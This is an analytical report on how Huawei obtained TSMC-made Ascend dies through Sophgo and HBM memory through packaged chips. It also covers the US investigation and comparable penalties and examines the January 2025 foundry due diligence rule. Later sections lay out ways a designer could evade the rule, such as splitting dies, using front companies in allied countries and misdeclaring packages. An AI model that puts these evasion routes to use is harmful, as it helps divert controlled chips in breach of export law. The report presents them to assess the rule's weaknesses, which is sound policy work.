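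Huawei had another supplier, SMIC, China's most advanced contract foundry, but SMIC was struggling. CSIS's sources said in early 2025 that it could process about 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month and that only 20 percent of its 910B dies were fully functional, or about 16 per wafer. At that rate SMIC would have needed a little over six months to make 2 million good dies, and nine months to make 2.9 million, even if it had made nothing else. It also had to make phone chips and fill other customers' orders, so it would have taken much longer. The Financial Times reported a yield of about 40 percent, which would halve those times, but CSIS's sources said this was wrong.

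SMIC was also expanding. According to CSIS's sources, it expected to reach 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2025, partly by acquiring American-made equipment that other Chinese plants had stockpiled. Patel and colleagues forecast that by then SMIC's output would no longer limit Ascend production, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would. They expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out by about mid-2026, and Epoch AI's model also assumes that Huawei uses up the stockpile during 2026.

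The Sophgo orders therefore mainly gave Huawei time, allowing it to sell large numbers of AI processors for roughly two years while SMIC bought equipment and improved its process. Patel and colleagues say output of these processors would have been "much lower" without the TSMC dies. The difference is hard to estimate because Huawei might have made fewer phone chips to free capacity at SMIC.

The teardown also weakened the 910B as evidence of China's manufacturing ability. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had assumed that SMIC made the processor and treated it as a sign that Huawei could produce such chips at home. It attributed the 910B's smaller number of active cores to SMIC's low yield or limited capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* also assumed that SMIC had made the die. But Patel and colleagues say that every 910B and 910C obtained by the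 US government, TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies. A few purchased units cannot establish what share of Huawei's total production used TSMC dies, and CSIS's sources say that SMIC made 910B dies as well. Still, early 910B sales probably reflected TSMC's output in large part, which would make them a poor measure of SMIC's progress.

SemiAnalysis suspects that Huawei's access to TSMC did not end with Sophgo. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues reported a rumour, which they said they could not verify, that another company was still supplying Huawei with wafers. By September Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was using shell companies to have TSMC make network switches and a data center processor, the latter on a more advanced 5-nanometre process. They name no company, so this claim is much weaker than the one about Sophgo, where a physical die matched an order. TSMC says it has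 not supplied Huawei since 2020.

### What TSMC could have known

TSMC has not said publicly what Sophgo told it about the chip. The most obvious fact TSMC had, whatever Sophgo said, was the size of the die. Epoch AI puts the largest die a foundry can make in one piece at about 850 square millimetres, and the 910B's is 78 percent of that. Dies this large are expensive because many of them fail, and customers order them only for products that need a great deal of computing or communication on one die.

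The transistor count would also have suggested an AI processor. A 7-nanometre die of this area holds tens of billions of transistors, and a foundry can estimate the number reasonably well from the area without opening the design file. But size and transistor count alone cannot identify an AI processor, because network switches and server processors can also be very large.

The die's performance is a better test, and the fastest version of the 910B was well over the limit. CSET gives it a peak of 400 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which makes its total processing performance (TPP) 400 × 16, or 6,400, against a threshold of 4,800. The slowest version manages 280 trillion, for a TPP of 4,480. That is just under the threshold, but its performance density of 6.7 is above the October 2023 rule's limit of 5.92 for chips in that range. Under that rule, TSMC needed a licence to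 make either version for any company headquartered in China, whether or not Huawei was involved.

Wafers shipped before that rule took effect in November 2023 are harder to judge, because the 2022 limit also depended on the chip's transfer rate. The separate ban on supplying Huawei without a licence applied in both periods.

Heim argued that the design was plainly for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China, particularly given the risk of it reaching a restricted company such as Huawei. This is the more damaging criticism of TSMC because it applies even if TSMC did not realise that Sophgo was a front. TSMC knew that its customer was Chinese and only had to ask whether a die of nearly 666 square millimetres, from a company that designed AI chips, was likely to exceed the limit.

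Could TSMC also have recognised the design as Huawei's? It had made the original Ascend 910 in 2019, so it had something to compare. Tom's Hardware gives these measurements of the two compute dies:

| | Ascend 910 (2019) | Ascend 910B |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 14.6 × 31.25 mm | 21.32 × 31.22 mm |
| Area | 456.25 mm² | 665.61 mm² |
| AI cores on the die | 32 | apparently 25 |

The long sides of the two dies differ by only 0.03 millimetres. CSET also found the core designs very similar, though each core in the 910B has a second unit for operations on lists of numbers. But the newer die is 46 percent larger, has fewer cores and carries six times as much of one type of on-chip memory. A search for an exact copy would have missed the resemblance, though a chip engineer who knew the first die well might have noticed it.

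TSMC made dies that matched Huawei's 910B. Before Sophgo's name came out, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* had argued that the processor was so complex that Huawei could not possibly "sneak" it past the foundry through an intermediary. That argument fails unless someone at TSMC recognised the design and let it through, and there is no public evidence of that. The article also said that TSMC had uncovered a plan to make the 910B there and had refused the work. If that is right, TSMC had a specific reason to watch for the design before it made the dies.

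TSMC may have missed the similarity for more ordinary reasons. The analysts who compared the dies knew that Huawei had sold both, whereas TSMC had an order from Sophgo. TSMC also handles many designs under confidentiality agreements, and its contracts may not have allowed it to study Sophgo's files or compare them with Huawei's. The rules at the time let foundries rely heavily on a customer's own description of a chip. BIS did not change this until November 2026, when it told foundries that they could no longer rely on the customer's specifications to judge a chip's performance (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*).

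On the public evidence, TSMC had good reason to suspect that the chip was too powerful to sell to a Chinese company without a licence. The evidence that it should have suspected Huawei's involvement in particular is weaker. This could matter legally because the restrictions on Huawei depend on what the foundry knew about the buyer.

### The US investigation

In October 2024, TSMC said it was not aware of being under investigation, and Data Center Dynamics cited reports that nobody was suggesting it had deliberately broken the rules. But in April 2025, two people told Reuters that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo and that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle.

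That figure is based on the legal maximum, which is twice the value of the transactions. It is an upper limit for orders of a given size, not a prediction of what BIS will ask for. Patel and colleagues wrote the same month that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", which goes beyond what Reuters had reported. They also described the fine as twice TSMC's profit, but by their own account $500 million was the price of the wafers, so the profit would have been smaller.

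When BIS believes a company has broken the rules, it typically sends a "proposed charging letter" that sets out the alleged violations and how it calculated the penalty. The company has 30 days to respond. Claims Journal reported that there had been no public action against TSMC by April 2025. TSMC said it was committed to complying with the law and was cooperating with the Commerce Department. BIS appears to have announced no charge, settlement or penalty since then, and it is not publicly known whether the investigation is still open.

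Another case suggests how large a penalty might be. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36.2 million for selling sensors and automotive software to Huawei and its listed affiliates without a licence. The sales were worth about $72.4 million and ran from 16 September 2020 to September 2024, according to BIS (2026). Like TSMC's dies, the goods came under US law through the foreign direct product rule.

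According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), Bosch's compliance staff had misunderstood the rule, and at least five outside companies had warned Bosch or its sensor subsidiary that it might apply. Bosch had not been deceived about its customer. But it reported itself, stopped the sales and cooperated, and BIS set the penalty at half the value of the transactions. The Justice Department declined to prosecute on condition that Bosch give up its profits from the sales.

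In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip manufacturing equipment, settled for about $252 million over 56 shipments to SMIC. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) notes that this was the statutory maximum and the second-highest penalty in BIS's history. The highest was the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 over its sales to Huawei.

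| Company | Year of settlement | Value of the goods | Penalty | Penalty as a share of value | Same share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | 2023 | over $1.1 billion | $300 million | about 27% | about $136 million |
| Applied Materials | 2026 | about $126 million | about $252 million | about 200% | about $1 billion |
| Bosch | 2026 | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% | $250 million |

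A $1 billion penalty for TSMC would be more than three times the record and 27 times what Bosch agreed to pay, but no harsher than Applied Materials' penalty in proportion to sales. Even at Bosch's lower ratio of penalty to sales, TSMC would owe $250 million. TSMC could argue for leniency because it told the US government about the die and stopped shipping. But it did so after TechInsights had found the die, and BIS may give less credit for that than for disclosing a violation the company discovered itself.

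Total penalties imposed by BIS rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the agency, said in 2026 that the year's total was already double that of 2025, according to Torres Trade Law. At his nomination hearing in February 2025, Kessler had called the reports of TSMC chips going to Huawei "a huge concern". The US also has reasons to be lenient with TSMC, which makes most of Nvidia's processors and in March 2025 promised to invest another $100 billion in American plants. Reuters could not establish how the administration intended to balance these interests against enforcement.

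## Memory chips obtained through packaged products, 2024 to 2025

The dies TSMC made for Sophgo were of little use without memory beside them. According to SemiAnalysis, each of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors needs about eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Most Chinese companies could buy HBM openly from South Korea until the end of 2024. BIS restricted its sale in December 2024, but some reportedly continued to reach China inside cheap packaged chips.

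### Why AI processors need HBM

An AI model is mostly a long list of numbers, and a processor has to read many of them from memory for each word it generates. Suppose a model fills 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 1,000 gigabytes a second. The processor can read the whole model ten times a second, so a single user gets at most about ten words a second, however quickly the processor does arithmetic. Answering many users at once helps, because the processor can use the numbers it reads for all of them, but slow memory still leaves it idle much of the time.

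HBM is fast because its makers stack the memory dies and the packager places the stack right next to the processor. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* reports that all advanced AI chips now use this design. It also cites an estimate by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Designers can use slower, ordinary memory instead, but Patel and colleagues consider it unsuitable for running leading language models at scale.

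Three companies dominate the HBM market: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Huawei's HBM came mainly from Samsung, which had trouble getting its memory into Western AI chips. Patel and colleagues say Samsung instead sold the memory to Chinese customers, who passed it to Huawei.

Huawei could not lawfully have bought the memory directly from Samsung without a licence, because the Entity List restrictions of 2020 could cover memory as well as processors. A report carried by SemiWiki says that samples of Huawei's chips contained memory from both Samsung and SK Hynix, though both companies said they had stopped doing business with Huawei after the restrictions. The companies' statements could still be true if their other customers supplied the memory to Huawei.

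### The December 2024 control

BIS announced the HBM control on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. It explained in the Federal Register (2024) that Chinese-designed AI chips relied on imported HBM, and that it wanted to slow China's efforts to make such chips for itself. The control uses a new measure:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimetres

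A new control-list entry, 3A090.c, covers memory stacks with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded that limit. For example, a stack that delivers 400 gigabytes a second and covers 110 square millimetres has a density of about 3.6. BIS chose density rather than total bandwidth so that designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks.

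Sellers need a licence to send this memory to China, Macau or another D:5 country. The ultimate-parent test also applies, so a Huawei subsidiary in Vietnam faces the same restriction as Huawei in Shenzhen. BIS reviews applications to supply Chinese-owned companies with a presumption of denial.

BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows a seller headquartered in the US or certain allied countries to supply memory with a density below 3.3 without a licence, but only directly to the company designing the finished chip and never through a distributor. The memory must go straight to the packager, and the finished chip must generally stay below the performance limits. Unless the packager is headquartered in the US or an allied country, it must send the finished chips back to the seller, who counts the memory in them, evidently to detect any that went missing during packaging.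 A discrepancy of more than 1 percent is a red flag, and the seller has 60 days to report it to BIS if it cannot resolve it.

Accounts differ on whether the rule kept HBM2E, an older generation of memory one step above HBM2, out of China. CSIS says China could still get HBM2 under tight conditions but nothing newer, whereas Patel and colleagues say the control applied only to memory more advanced than HBM2E. CSIS's account better fits what SemiAnalysis says happened next, since a buyer who could get HBM2E on its own would have had little reason to buy it inside another product.

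Entry 3A090.c does not cover a package that combines HBM with a logic die (a die that does calculations) if the package's main function is processing. The ordinary limits on computing power apply instead, and BIS considered them "sufficient" to deal with any concern about the memory inside.

This is reasonable for a genuine AI processor if, as BIS assumes, the customer wants the processor rather than the memory inside it. Powerful processors need a licence anyway, and BIS had already decided to tolerate sales of weaker ones. Nvidia could therefore keep selling China the H20, which it had slowed down to comply with the 2023 rule, even though the H20 contained HBM3, which Chinese designers could no longer buy separately.

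### Samsung, CoAsia, Faraday and SPIL

In April 2025 Patel and colleagues reported that Samsung's HBM2E was still reaching China through a chain of companies. They said CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, shipped the memory to Faraday, a Taiwanese company that designs custom chips for clients. Faraday had SPIL, a Taiwanese packager, package the memory with a cheap 16-nanometre logic die. Faraday then shipped the packages to China, where the buyers could recover the memory.

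On this account, none of the sales would clearly have needed a licence. The HBM control does not generally apply to sales between Taiwanese companies without a Chinese parent. The ban on distributors and the requirement to count the memory apply only to sellers who use the exception. When the memory left for China, it was already part of a package that could be mistaken for a weak processor.

Whether the shipments were "technically allowed", as Patel and colleagues called them, depends on what the logic die did. In September 2025 they described the products as "non-functional chips", which suggests that processing was not the chips' main function. BIS's rule also controls HBM attached to a die that serves only as its control interface. If the die did no useful processing, the packages probably needed a licence. The exporter had a better case if the die worked, but only as long as the exporter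 did not know that the memory was going to Huawei or another listed company.

The published evidence for the route is mostly financial. CoAsia's revenue rose sharply in early 2025, just after the control took effect, and had returned to normal by September. Patel and colleagues believed the shipments had stopped because of their own disclosures, made privately in late January and later in public. The timing fits their account, but a distributor's revenue can also rise because prices go up or another product sells well, and revenue figures do not show where the goods ended up. Patel and colleagues also warned that HBM might still be reaching China in other ways.

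In response, a Samsung spokesperson told Wccftech that the company "strictly complies" with US export regulations (*Huawei's Ascend 910C AI Chip Cluster “CloudMatrix” To Outperform NVIDIA's “Blackwell” GB200*, 2025). This doesn't address what CoAsia did with the memory, and it could be true even if the whole account is right, because Samsung's own sale may not have needed a licence. Patel and colleagues include no response from CoAsia, Faraday or SPIL, and they do not establish what any of the three knew about the eventual buyers.

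### How this differs from ordering processor dies

Sophgo allegedly hid the real buyer from TSMC, and TSMC may also have had a misleading description of the chip. Faraday's exporter would not have needed to lie about the product, because the package existed and its logic die was so weak that an accurate calculation of its total processing performance (TPP) would have given a low figure.

The design was suspicious because it paired expensive HBM with a cheap 16-nanometre die that was unlikely to need the extra speed, which is HBM's only advantage. Patel estimates that memory makes up about half the cost of an Nvidia AI chip, but it would have made up most of the cost of one of these packages. An engineer who saw both parts might well have questioned the combination.

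As the packager, SPIL handled both parts. The January 2025 foundry due diligence rule gave packagers duties that depend partly on whether a package contains HBM. But the rule's transistor limits start at 30 billion, according to ArentFox Schiff, far more than a cheap 16-nanometre die is likely to have. The limits were meant to catch powerful processors described as weak ones, and would probably have missed a weak processor bought for its memory.

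### How much memory China obtained

Nearly all the detailed figures come from SemiAnalysis, which changed its description of them during 2025. In April, Patel and colleagues said Huawei had stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks before the ban, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. In September, Patel and colleagues gave the same total for China as a whole, and said it included stacks from suppliers other than Samsung and stacks shipped by other methods.

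| Source of the memory | HBM stacks | Number of 910Cs at eight stacks each |
|---|---|---|
| Direct from Samsung, between the announcement and the compliance date | 7.0 million | 875,000 |
| Direct from Samsung, at other times | 4.4 million | 550,000 |
| Other suppliers and methods of shipment | 1.6 million | 200,000 |
| Total | 13.0 million | about 1.6 million |

The figure in the first row, 7 million stacks, is surprisingly large. To ship that many in the 29 days between the announcement and the compliance date, Samsung would have had to send about 240,000 a day, presumably many of them from inventory. Patel and colleagues write that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter", so the figure may cover more than a month.

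Chinese buyers had time to prepare. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that the US was likely to restrict HBM, and by early August Chinese companies were already stockpiling it on a massive scale, according to CSIS. Most of this buying was probably legal, provided the sellers did not know that Huawei was the customer.

SemiAnalysis has not published a separate figure for the memory that went through CoAsia and Faraday. If the total includes it, it most likely belongs in the last row, because it did not come directly from Samsung. That row also includes memory from other suppliers, including some that Chinese companies could have bought before the ban. The packaged route therefore probably supplied fewer than 1.6 million stacks, or less than an eighth of the total. The delay in enforcing the rule seems to have let Chinese buyers obtain much more.

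TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) reports a vaguer estimate from CSIS, that Huawei had enough HBM in stock for more than a year's production. The output that SemiAnalysis forecast for Huawei in 2025 would need 5.8 million stacks at four per die, the ratio in a 910C. A stock of 13 million would have lasted more than two years at that rate, so the two estimates are compatible, but a stock half that size would also fit CSIS's estimate.

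The memory stockpile was close to what the TSMC dies required. The 2.9 million dies in SemiAnalysis's estimate would have needed 11.6 million stacks. If Huawei had access to nearly all of China's HBM, it had enough for almost every die from the Sophgo orders, but for few additional dies from SMIC.

It is less clear when the memory would run out. Based on SemiAnalysis's production figures, Huawei's processors used 7.9 to 8.9 million stacks in 2024 and 2025, leaving at least 4 million of the 13 million. But Patel and colleagues expected a shortage by the end of 2025. Packaging failures could explain much of the difference. If a quarter of the packages failed and Huawei lost the memory in them, it would have used 10.5 to 11.8 million stacks. Other Chinese chip designers also need HBM, and the 13 million may include their share.

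### Whether memory now limits Huawei's output

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast that memory would replace dies as the limit on Huawei's output. They estimated that SMIC could make enough dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if the memory were available. That many processors would need about 40 million memory stacks, but SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, to produce only about 2 million, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 processors.

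Any HBM left over from 2025 would have helped only a little. The 1.2 to 2.5 million stacks that remain after the packaging losses estimated above would be enough for 150,000 to 310,000 more 910C chips.

China's position in trade talks also suggests that memory was the tighter limit. Patel and colleagues say that Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers. The request doesn't prove this, because negotiators sometimes ask for what they think they can get.

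The forecast could be wrong if CXMT moved faster than expected. Patel and colleagues say the company had enough factory capacity to make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year, but had not yet installed the equipment to convert its ordinary production lines. CXMT had reportedly started buying HBM equipment in February 2024, and BIS left it off the Entity List that December. CSIS attributes the omission to the value of CXMT's orders to equipment makers, and mentions an unconfirmed report that Japan lobbied against listing it.

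CXMT had ample money in 2026. It joined Shanghai's Star Market in July and earned 77.6 billion yuan ($11.6 billion) in the first half of the year, after a loss of 2.3 billion yuan a year earlier, according to Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026). Demand from AI data centers had pushed up memory prices around the world. CXMT could spend the profits on HBM production, but high prices for ordinary memory also make it more expensive to take existing lines out of use. The earnings cover all the memory CXMT sells, so they are a poor measure of how much HBM it makes.

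Other Chinese companies are also trying to make HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Third Chinese company begins HBM memory production for AI processors* lists Wuhan Xinxin and the packaging company Tongfu alongside CXMT, which had been making HBM2 for some time. HBM2 is slower than the HBM2E in Huawei's existing processors, so it is not a full replacement.

Memory was therefore probably a tighter limit than processor dies in 2026. By SemiAnalysis's figures, Chinese companies would have had to make about 20 times as much HBM as it expected from CXMT to use all the dies SMIC could produce. Even if that forecast was wrong by a wide margin, HBM would still have been short. But without figures for China's actual HBM output in 2026, we can't tell how many fewer processors Huawei made as a result.

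## The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025

When TSMC made dies for Sophgo, US rules let it rely heavily on the customer's own description of the chip. On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS announced the foundry due diligence rule, which was meant to end this. A foundry or packager must now assume that an advanced chip needs a licence until it can show otherwise. It can rely on the customer's word only if the customer is a chip designer that BIS has approved or that meets set criteria. BIS required compliance from 31 January.

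The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had tried a milder measure in October 2023, when it told foundries to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a red flag. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. Huawei's 910B may be an example. Nvidia's A100 has about 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres, and at the same density the 910B's die would have about 44 billion, which is below the threshold.

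BIS therefore chose two facts that a foundry can check without trusting the customer. A foundry always knows which process generation it is using, and it can estimate the number of transistors from the size of the die. But neither fact directly measures computing power, and a chip designer can exploit that.

### The presumption

A foundry or packager must presume that a logic chip falls under 3A090.a if it is made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with raised rather than flat transistors. Chipmakers have used such processes since the mid-2010s for phones, network equipment and many other products. CSIS notes that the rule therefore reaches well beyond AI, and that a foundry could be unable to export a harmless chip because no party acceptable under the rule would vouch for it.

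The foundry must also presume that the chip is for data centers. Otherwise, a customer could escape the control by calling a data center chip a desktop chip, because entry 3A090.a excludes chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centers.

The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers. It covers shipments anywhere in the world, because BIS had just introduced a worldwide licence requirement as part of its quota scheme for AI chips. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce that scheme. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China said this had left doubt about whether foundries still had to make the new checks.

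### Three ways to rebut it

The first way for a foundry to rebut the presumption depends on who designed the chip. If BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets the criteria for an "authorized" one, the foundry may accept the designer's datasheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and performance density. Figures below the thresholds in 3A090.a are enough to rebut the presumption, regardless of how many transistors the chip has.

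If the designer doesn't qualify, the foundry can package the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attest to the number of transistors in the finished package. BIS reasoned that a foundry doing its own packaging would know what the final product was. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* notes that BIS created no list of approved foundries, so a foundry can use this route without prior vetting.

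The remaining option is for a BIS-approved outsourced packager (OSAT) to package the chip and attest to the same count. BIS's first list of approved packagers had 24 names, including Amkor, ASE, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, but no Chinese companies.

The transistor limits for the two packaging routes depend on the year of shipment and on whether the package contains HBM:

| Year in which the shipment is completed | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
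|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | No separate figure |
| 2029 onward | 30 billion | 40 billion |

BIS presumably raised the limit for packages without HBM because ordinary chips gain transistors with each generation. It set no figure for 2028, which looks like a drafting mistake. Under the literal text, the limit would fall back to 30 billion transistors that year and then rise to 40 billion in 2029, but BIS probably meant the 35 billion figure to last until 2029. The law firm WSGR describes the HBM condition and the yearly limits as two tests that a chip must pass together, which gives the same answer in the years for which BIS set a figure.

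The same note contains a worse mistake further down, where the wording would have foundries treat chips *below* the limits as controlled. BIS's explanation at the start of the rule makes clear that it meant the opposite.

To estimate the transistor count, the foundry or packager can use a simple formula:

approximate transistors in a package = sum over its advanced dies of (transistor density of the process × die area)

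The density is the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, which is usually more than a real design contains. BIS accepts that the resulting estimate may be much too high. A chip that passes on this estimate is safely below the limit. If a chip is borderline, the foundry can use standard design software to estimate its transistor count from the customer's layout file. TSMC's 7-nanometre process can fit roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a package reaches 30 billion with about 333 square millimetres of silicon.

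### How a designer qualifies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) describes both approved and authorized designers as "trusted", but BIS examines only approved designers before they use the route.

BIS began with 33 approved designers. Most are American, from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to Apple, Microsoft, Boeing, and Block, a payments company that designs bitcoin mining chips. A few are foreign, such as Taiwan's MediaTek and Japan's Sony. Other companies can apply if they have designed chips or have credible plans to, unless their headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS thought companies based there might come under "significant pressure" to give foundries false information.

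An applicant must disclose its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, any links to governments or armed forces, and the advanced chips it expects to design and their known uses. It must also agree to let US officials inspect its premises. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments considers the company's compliance record, its business relationships and its ability to prevent diversion. The committee can later suspend or revoke the approval. A rejected company faces no new licence requirement and can apply again.

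Authorized status was much easier to get and required no application. Under the original rule, until April 2026, a designer had to have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5, two US lists made up mainly of allies. It could not be located in Macau or a D:5 country or have an ultimate parent there, and it had to give the foundry certain information to pass on to BIS.

For each authorized designer, the foundry completes a customer vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions. Some cover signs that the company may not be real, such as a missing website, an invalid address or an email address from another domain. Others cover its owners, its managers' links to organisations on US restricted-party lists, and oddities in the order, such as a quantity too large for the company or payment from an unrelated business in a third country. A "yes" is a red flag that the foundry must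 resolve before going ahead.

Every quarter, the foundry sends BIS the form with the designer's name and address, the chips the designer bought that fell or might have fallen under 3A090.a, and how many it bought. The first reports were due by 31 May 2025. BIS put the duty on foundries because only a few companies can make such chips, so a few reports can cover many designers.

These reports could expose a tiny company that orders a million large dies, but perhaps too late, because BIS might not learn of a shipment made on 1 May until the end of August. The required sales data also do not extend past the designer, so they would not show BIS who received the chips next.

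The rule requires foundries to complete the form only for authorized designers, although CSIS describes it as required for all their chip design customers. A foundry that uses one of the packaging routes for an unvetted company has to attest to a transistor count, and otherwise follows BIS's general know-your-customer guidance. The strictest paperwork therefore applies to companies in allied countries, and a Chinese designer with a small enough chip can avoid it.

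### An order like Sophgo's

If Sophgo had placed its order after January 2025, the Entity List would have blocked it. Even if BIS had never listed the company, TSMC would have had to presume that the die fell under 3A090.a because it was made at 7 nanometres. Sophgo is headquartered in Beijing, so it could not have been an approved or authorized designer, and TSMC could not have used Sophgo's performance figures to rebut the presumption.

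The remaining test would then have been the transistor count. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, the 910B's die of nearly 666 square millimetres would hold about 60 billion transistors. At the A100's lower density, it would hold 44 billion. Both figures exceed the 30 billion limit and the 40 billion limit due in 2029. The order would therefore have needed a licence, whether TSMC packaged the die or sent it to an approved packager.

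Under the rule, TSMC would not have needed to suspect Huawei or understand the design. This is the rule's main strength, because a foundry can measure a die far more reliably than it can identify a hidden buyer.

The order could still have gone through if the customer had lied. A company headquartered in Taiwan or Japan with no known Chinese parent could have qualified as an authorized designer by agreeing to share information. TSMC could then have accepted the company's statement that the chip was below the performance limits, and the count of 60 billion transistors would not have mattered. If the company was legally independent but secretly working for Huawei, it would have had to lie only about the chip's performance and intended user, not about its own ownership.

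TSMC would still have had to investigate obvious warning signs, fill in the vetting form and report the sale. Those checks make the deception harder, but TSMC would again have depended on a number the customer supplied.

The rule also leaves some doubt about who counts as the "designer". BIS defined five new terms, including "front-end fabricator", but not "designer". Taiwan's Alchip, for example, finished Phytium's processor designs. If a foundry treated a company in Alchip's position as the designer, a chip conceived in China could qualify for the easiest route. Nothing suggests that BIS intended this reading, and a careful foundry would ask who created the original design.

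### Dividing a processor among several dies

Chip designers increasingly build a large processor from several smaller dies, so the rule counts all the transistors in the finished package. If a package contains two dies with 20 billion transistors each, its count is 40 billion.

The foundry may have to release the dies before that package exists. If a customer plans to use an outside packager, the foundry needs the packager's attestation before it ships the dies, so the attestation has to describe the intended product. A customer could declare that each package would hold one die and later ask for two. For this to work, the approved packager would have to ignore the change, or the dies would have to go elsewhere. The false declaration would not have helped Sophgo, whose die exceeded the limit by itself, but it could help a customer with smaller dies.

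A designer can also stay under the 30-billion-transistor limit without misdescribing the package. The fastest 910B has a TPP of 6,400, or 9.6 per square millimetre of its die. Half of that die would have a TPP of 3,200 and, at the A100's transistor density, about 22 billion transistors. A foundry or approved packager could truthfully attest that a package containing one half was below the limit. But 3A090.a would still cover the half-sized chip if it were sold for data centers, because its performance density would remain 9.6, above the entry's limit of 5.92.

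Rebutting the presumption means that the foundry no longer has to assume the chip is controlled, so it may go back to relying on the customer's performance figures. Rebuttal does not make such a chip legal to sell to China without a licence. BIS considered a chip below the transistor limits "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI processor. That is probably true of most chips, but a designer trying to evade the rule could devote more of the die than usual to AI arithmetic.

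Two of these half-sized chips on one circuit board would provide the computing power of a whole 910B. Each would have its own package, so the foundry would count them separately. They would exchange data more slowly and use more energy than a single die, but AI developers already divide their largest jobs among thousands of processors.

A designer can also save transistors by moving functions such as external connections to a separate die made with an older process. The count covers only dies made with the processes that trigger the presumption, so this leaves the whole allowance for computation.

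A lower transistor limit would catch more of these designs, but also more phone and computer chips. A direct measure of performance would be more exact, but foundries may be unable to analyse their customers' designs. The transistor count is a compromise that works well against a very large die but less well against several small ones.

### The companies BIS listed, and PowerAIR

On the day it announced the rule, BIS also added 27 companies to the Entity List. According to Thompson Hine, it did so through two separate rules, one covering 16 companies and the other covering 11, all 11 of them in China. Malay Mail (2025) lists Zhipu, an AI developer that makes language models, among the 27, but Zhipu was not in the group that BIS connected with diverted chips.

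Eight of the 16 companies in that group have Sophgo or its brand name, Sophon, in their names or listed aliases, with addresses in Beijing, Qingdao, Wuhan, Wuxi, Xiamen, Fuzhou and Singapore. BIS presumes that it will refuse licences for all 16, and it applied the broad version of the foreign direct product rule to them, which has no performance threshold. In its press release, BIS said the companies were acting "at the behest of Beijing", but it published no evidence for this allegation, which is stronger than any in the listing rule.

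Listing so many affiliates at once makes it harder for Sophgo to keep operating under another of its names, but it would not stop someone from registering a new company. One of the 16 seems to have been fairly new when it was listed.

This was PowerAIR, a private company registered in Singapore in September 2023. *TSMC cuts ties with Singapore firm over chip found in Huawei processor* (Che, 2025) reported that TSMC had ended its relationship with the company after checking its own clients. Three people familiar with the matter said the discovery of the TSMC die in Huawei's processor had prompted the check. The report appeared on 10 January, five days before BIS announced the listing.

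PowerAIR listed its main business as engineering design and consultancy, and its registered office was in a skyscraper in Singapore's business district. It had no official website and no public phone number or email address, and Che could not reach it. TSMC and Huawei did not respond to questions. According to DIGITIMES, an investigation found that PowerAIR lacked engineering resources and had no partnerships with established chip design companies.

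There is much less evidence against PowerAIR than against Sophgo. A consultancy without engineers is an unusual customer for the world's most advanced foundry, and the US listing means officials also considered PowerAIR a risk. But TSMC has not publicly confirmed that it cut ties with PowerAIR, and no public document shows what PowerAIR ordered, whether TSMC delivered it or who received it. BIS gave the same reasons for listing all 16 companies, so the listing does not establish that PowerAIR had a role in the 910B orders or belonged to Sophgo.

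TSMC would not have had to complete the vetting form for PowerAIR. The form is only for authorized designers, and PowerAIR could not have become one because it was based in Singapore, which is not in Group A:1 or A:5. If the form had applied, PowerAIR would have failed the first question, about whether the customer has a website. PowerAIR could still have used a packaging route for a chip below 30 billion transistors if BIS had not listed the company.

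### TSMC's response

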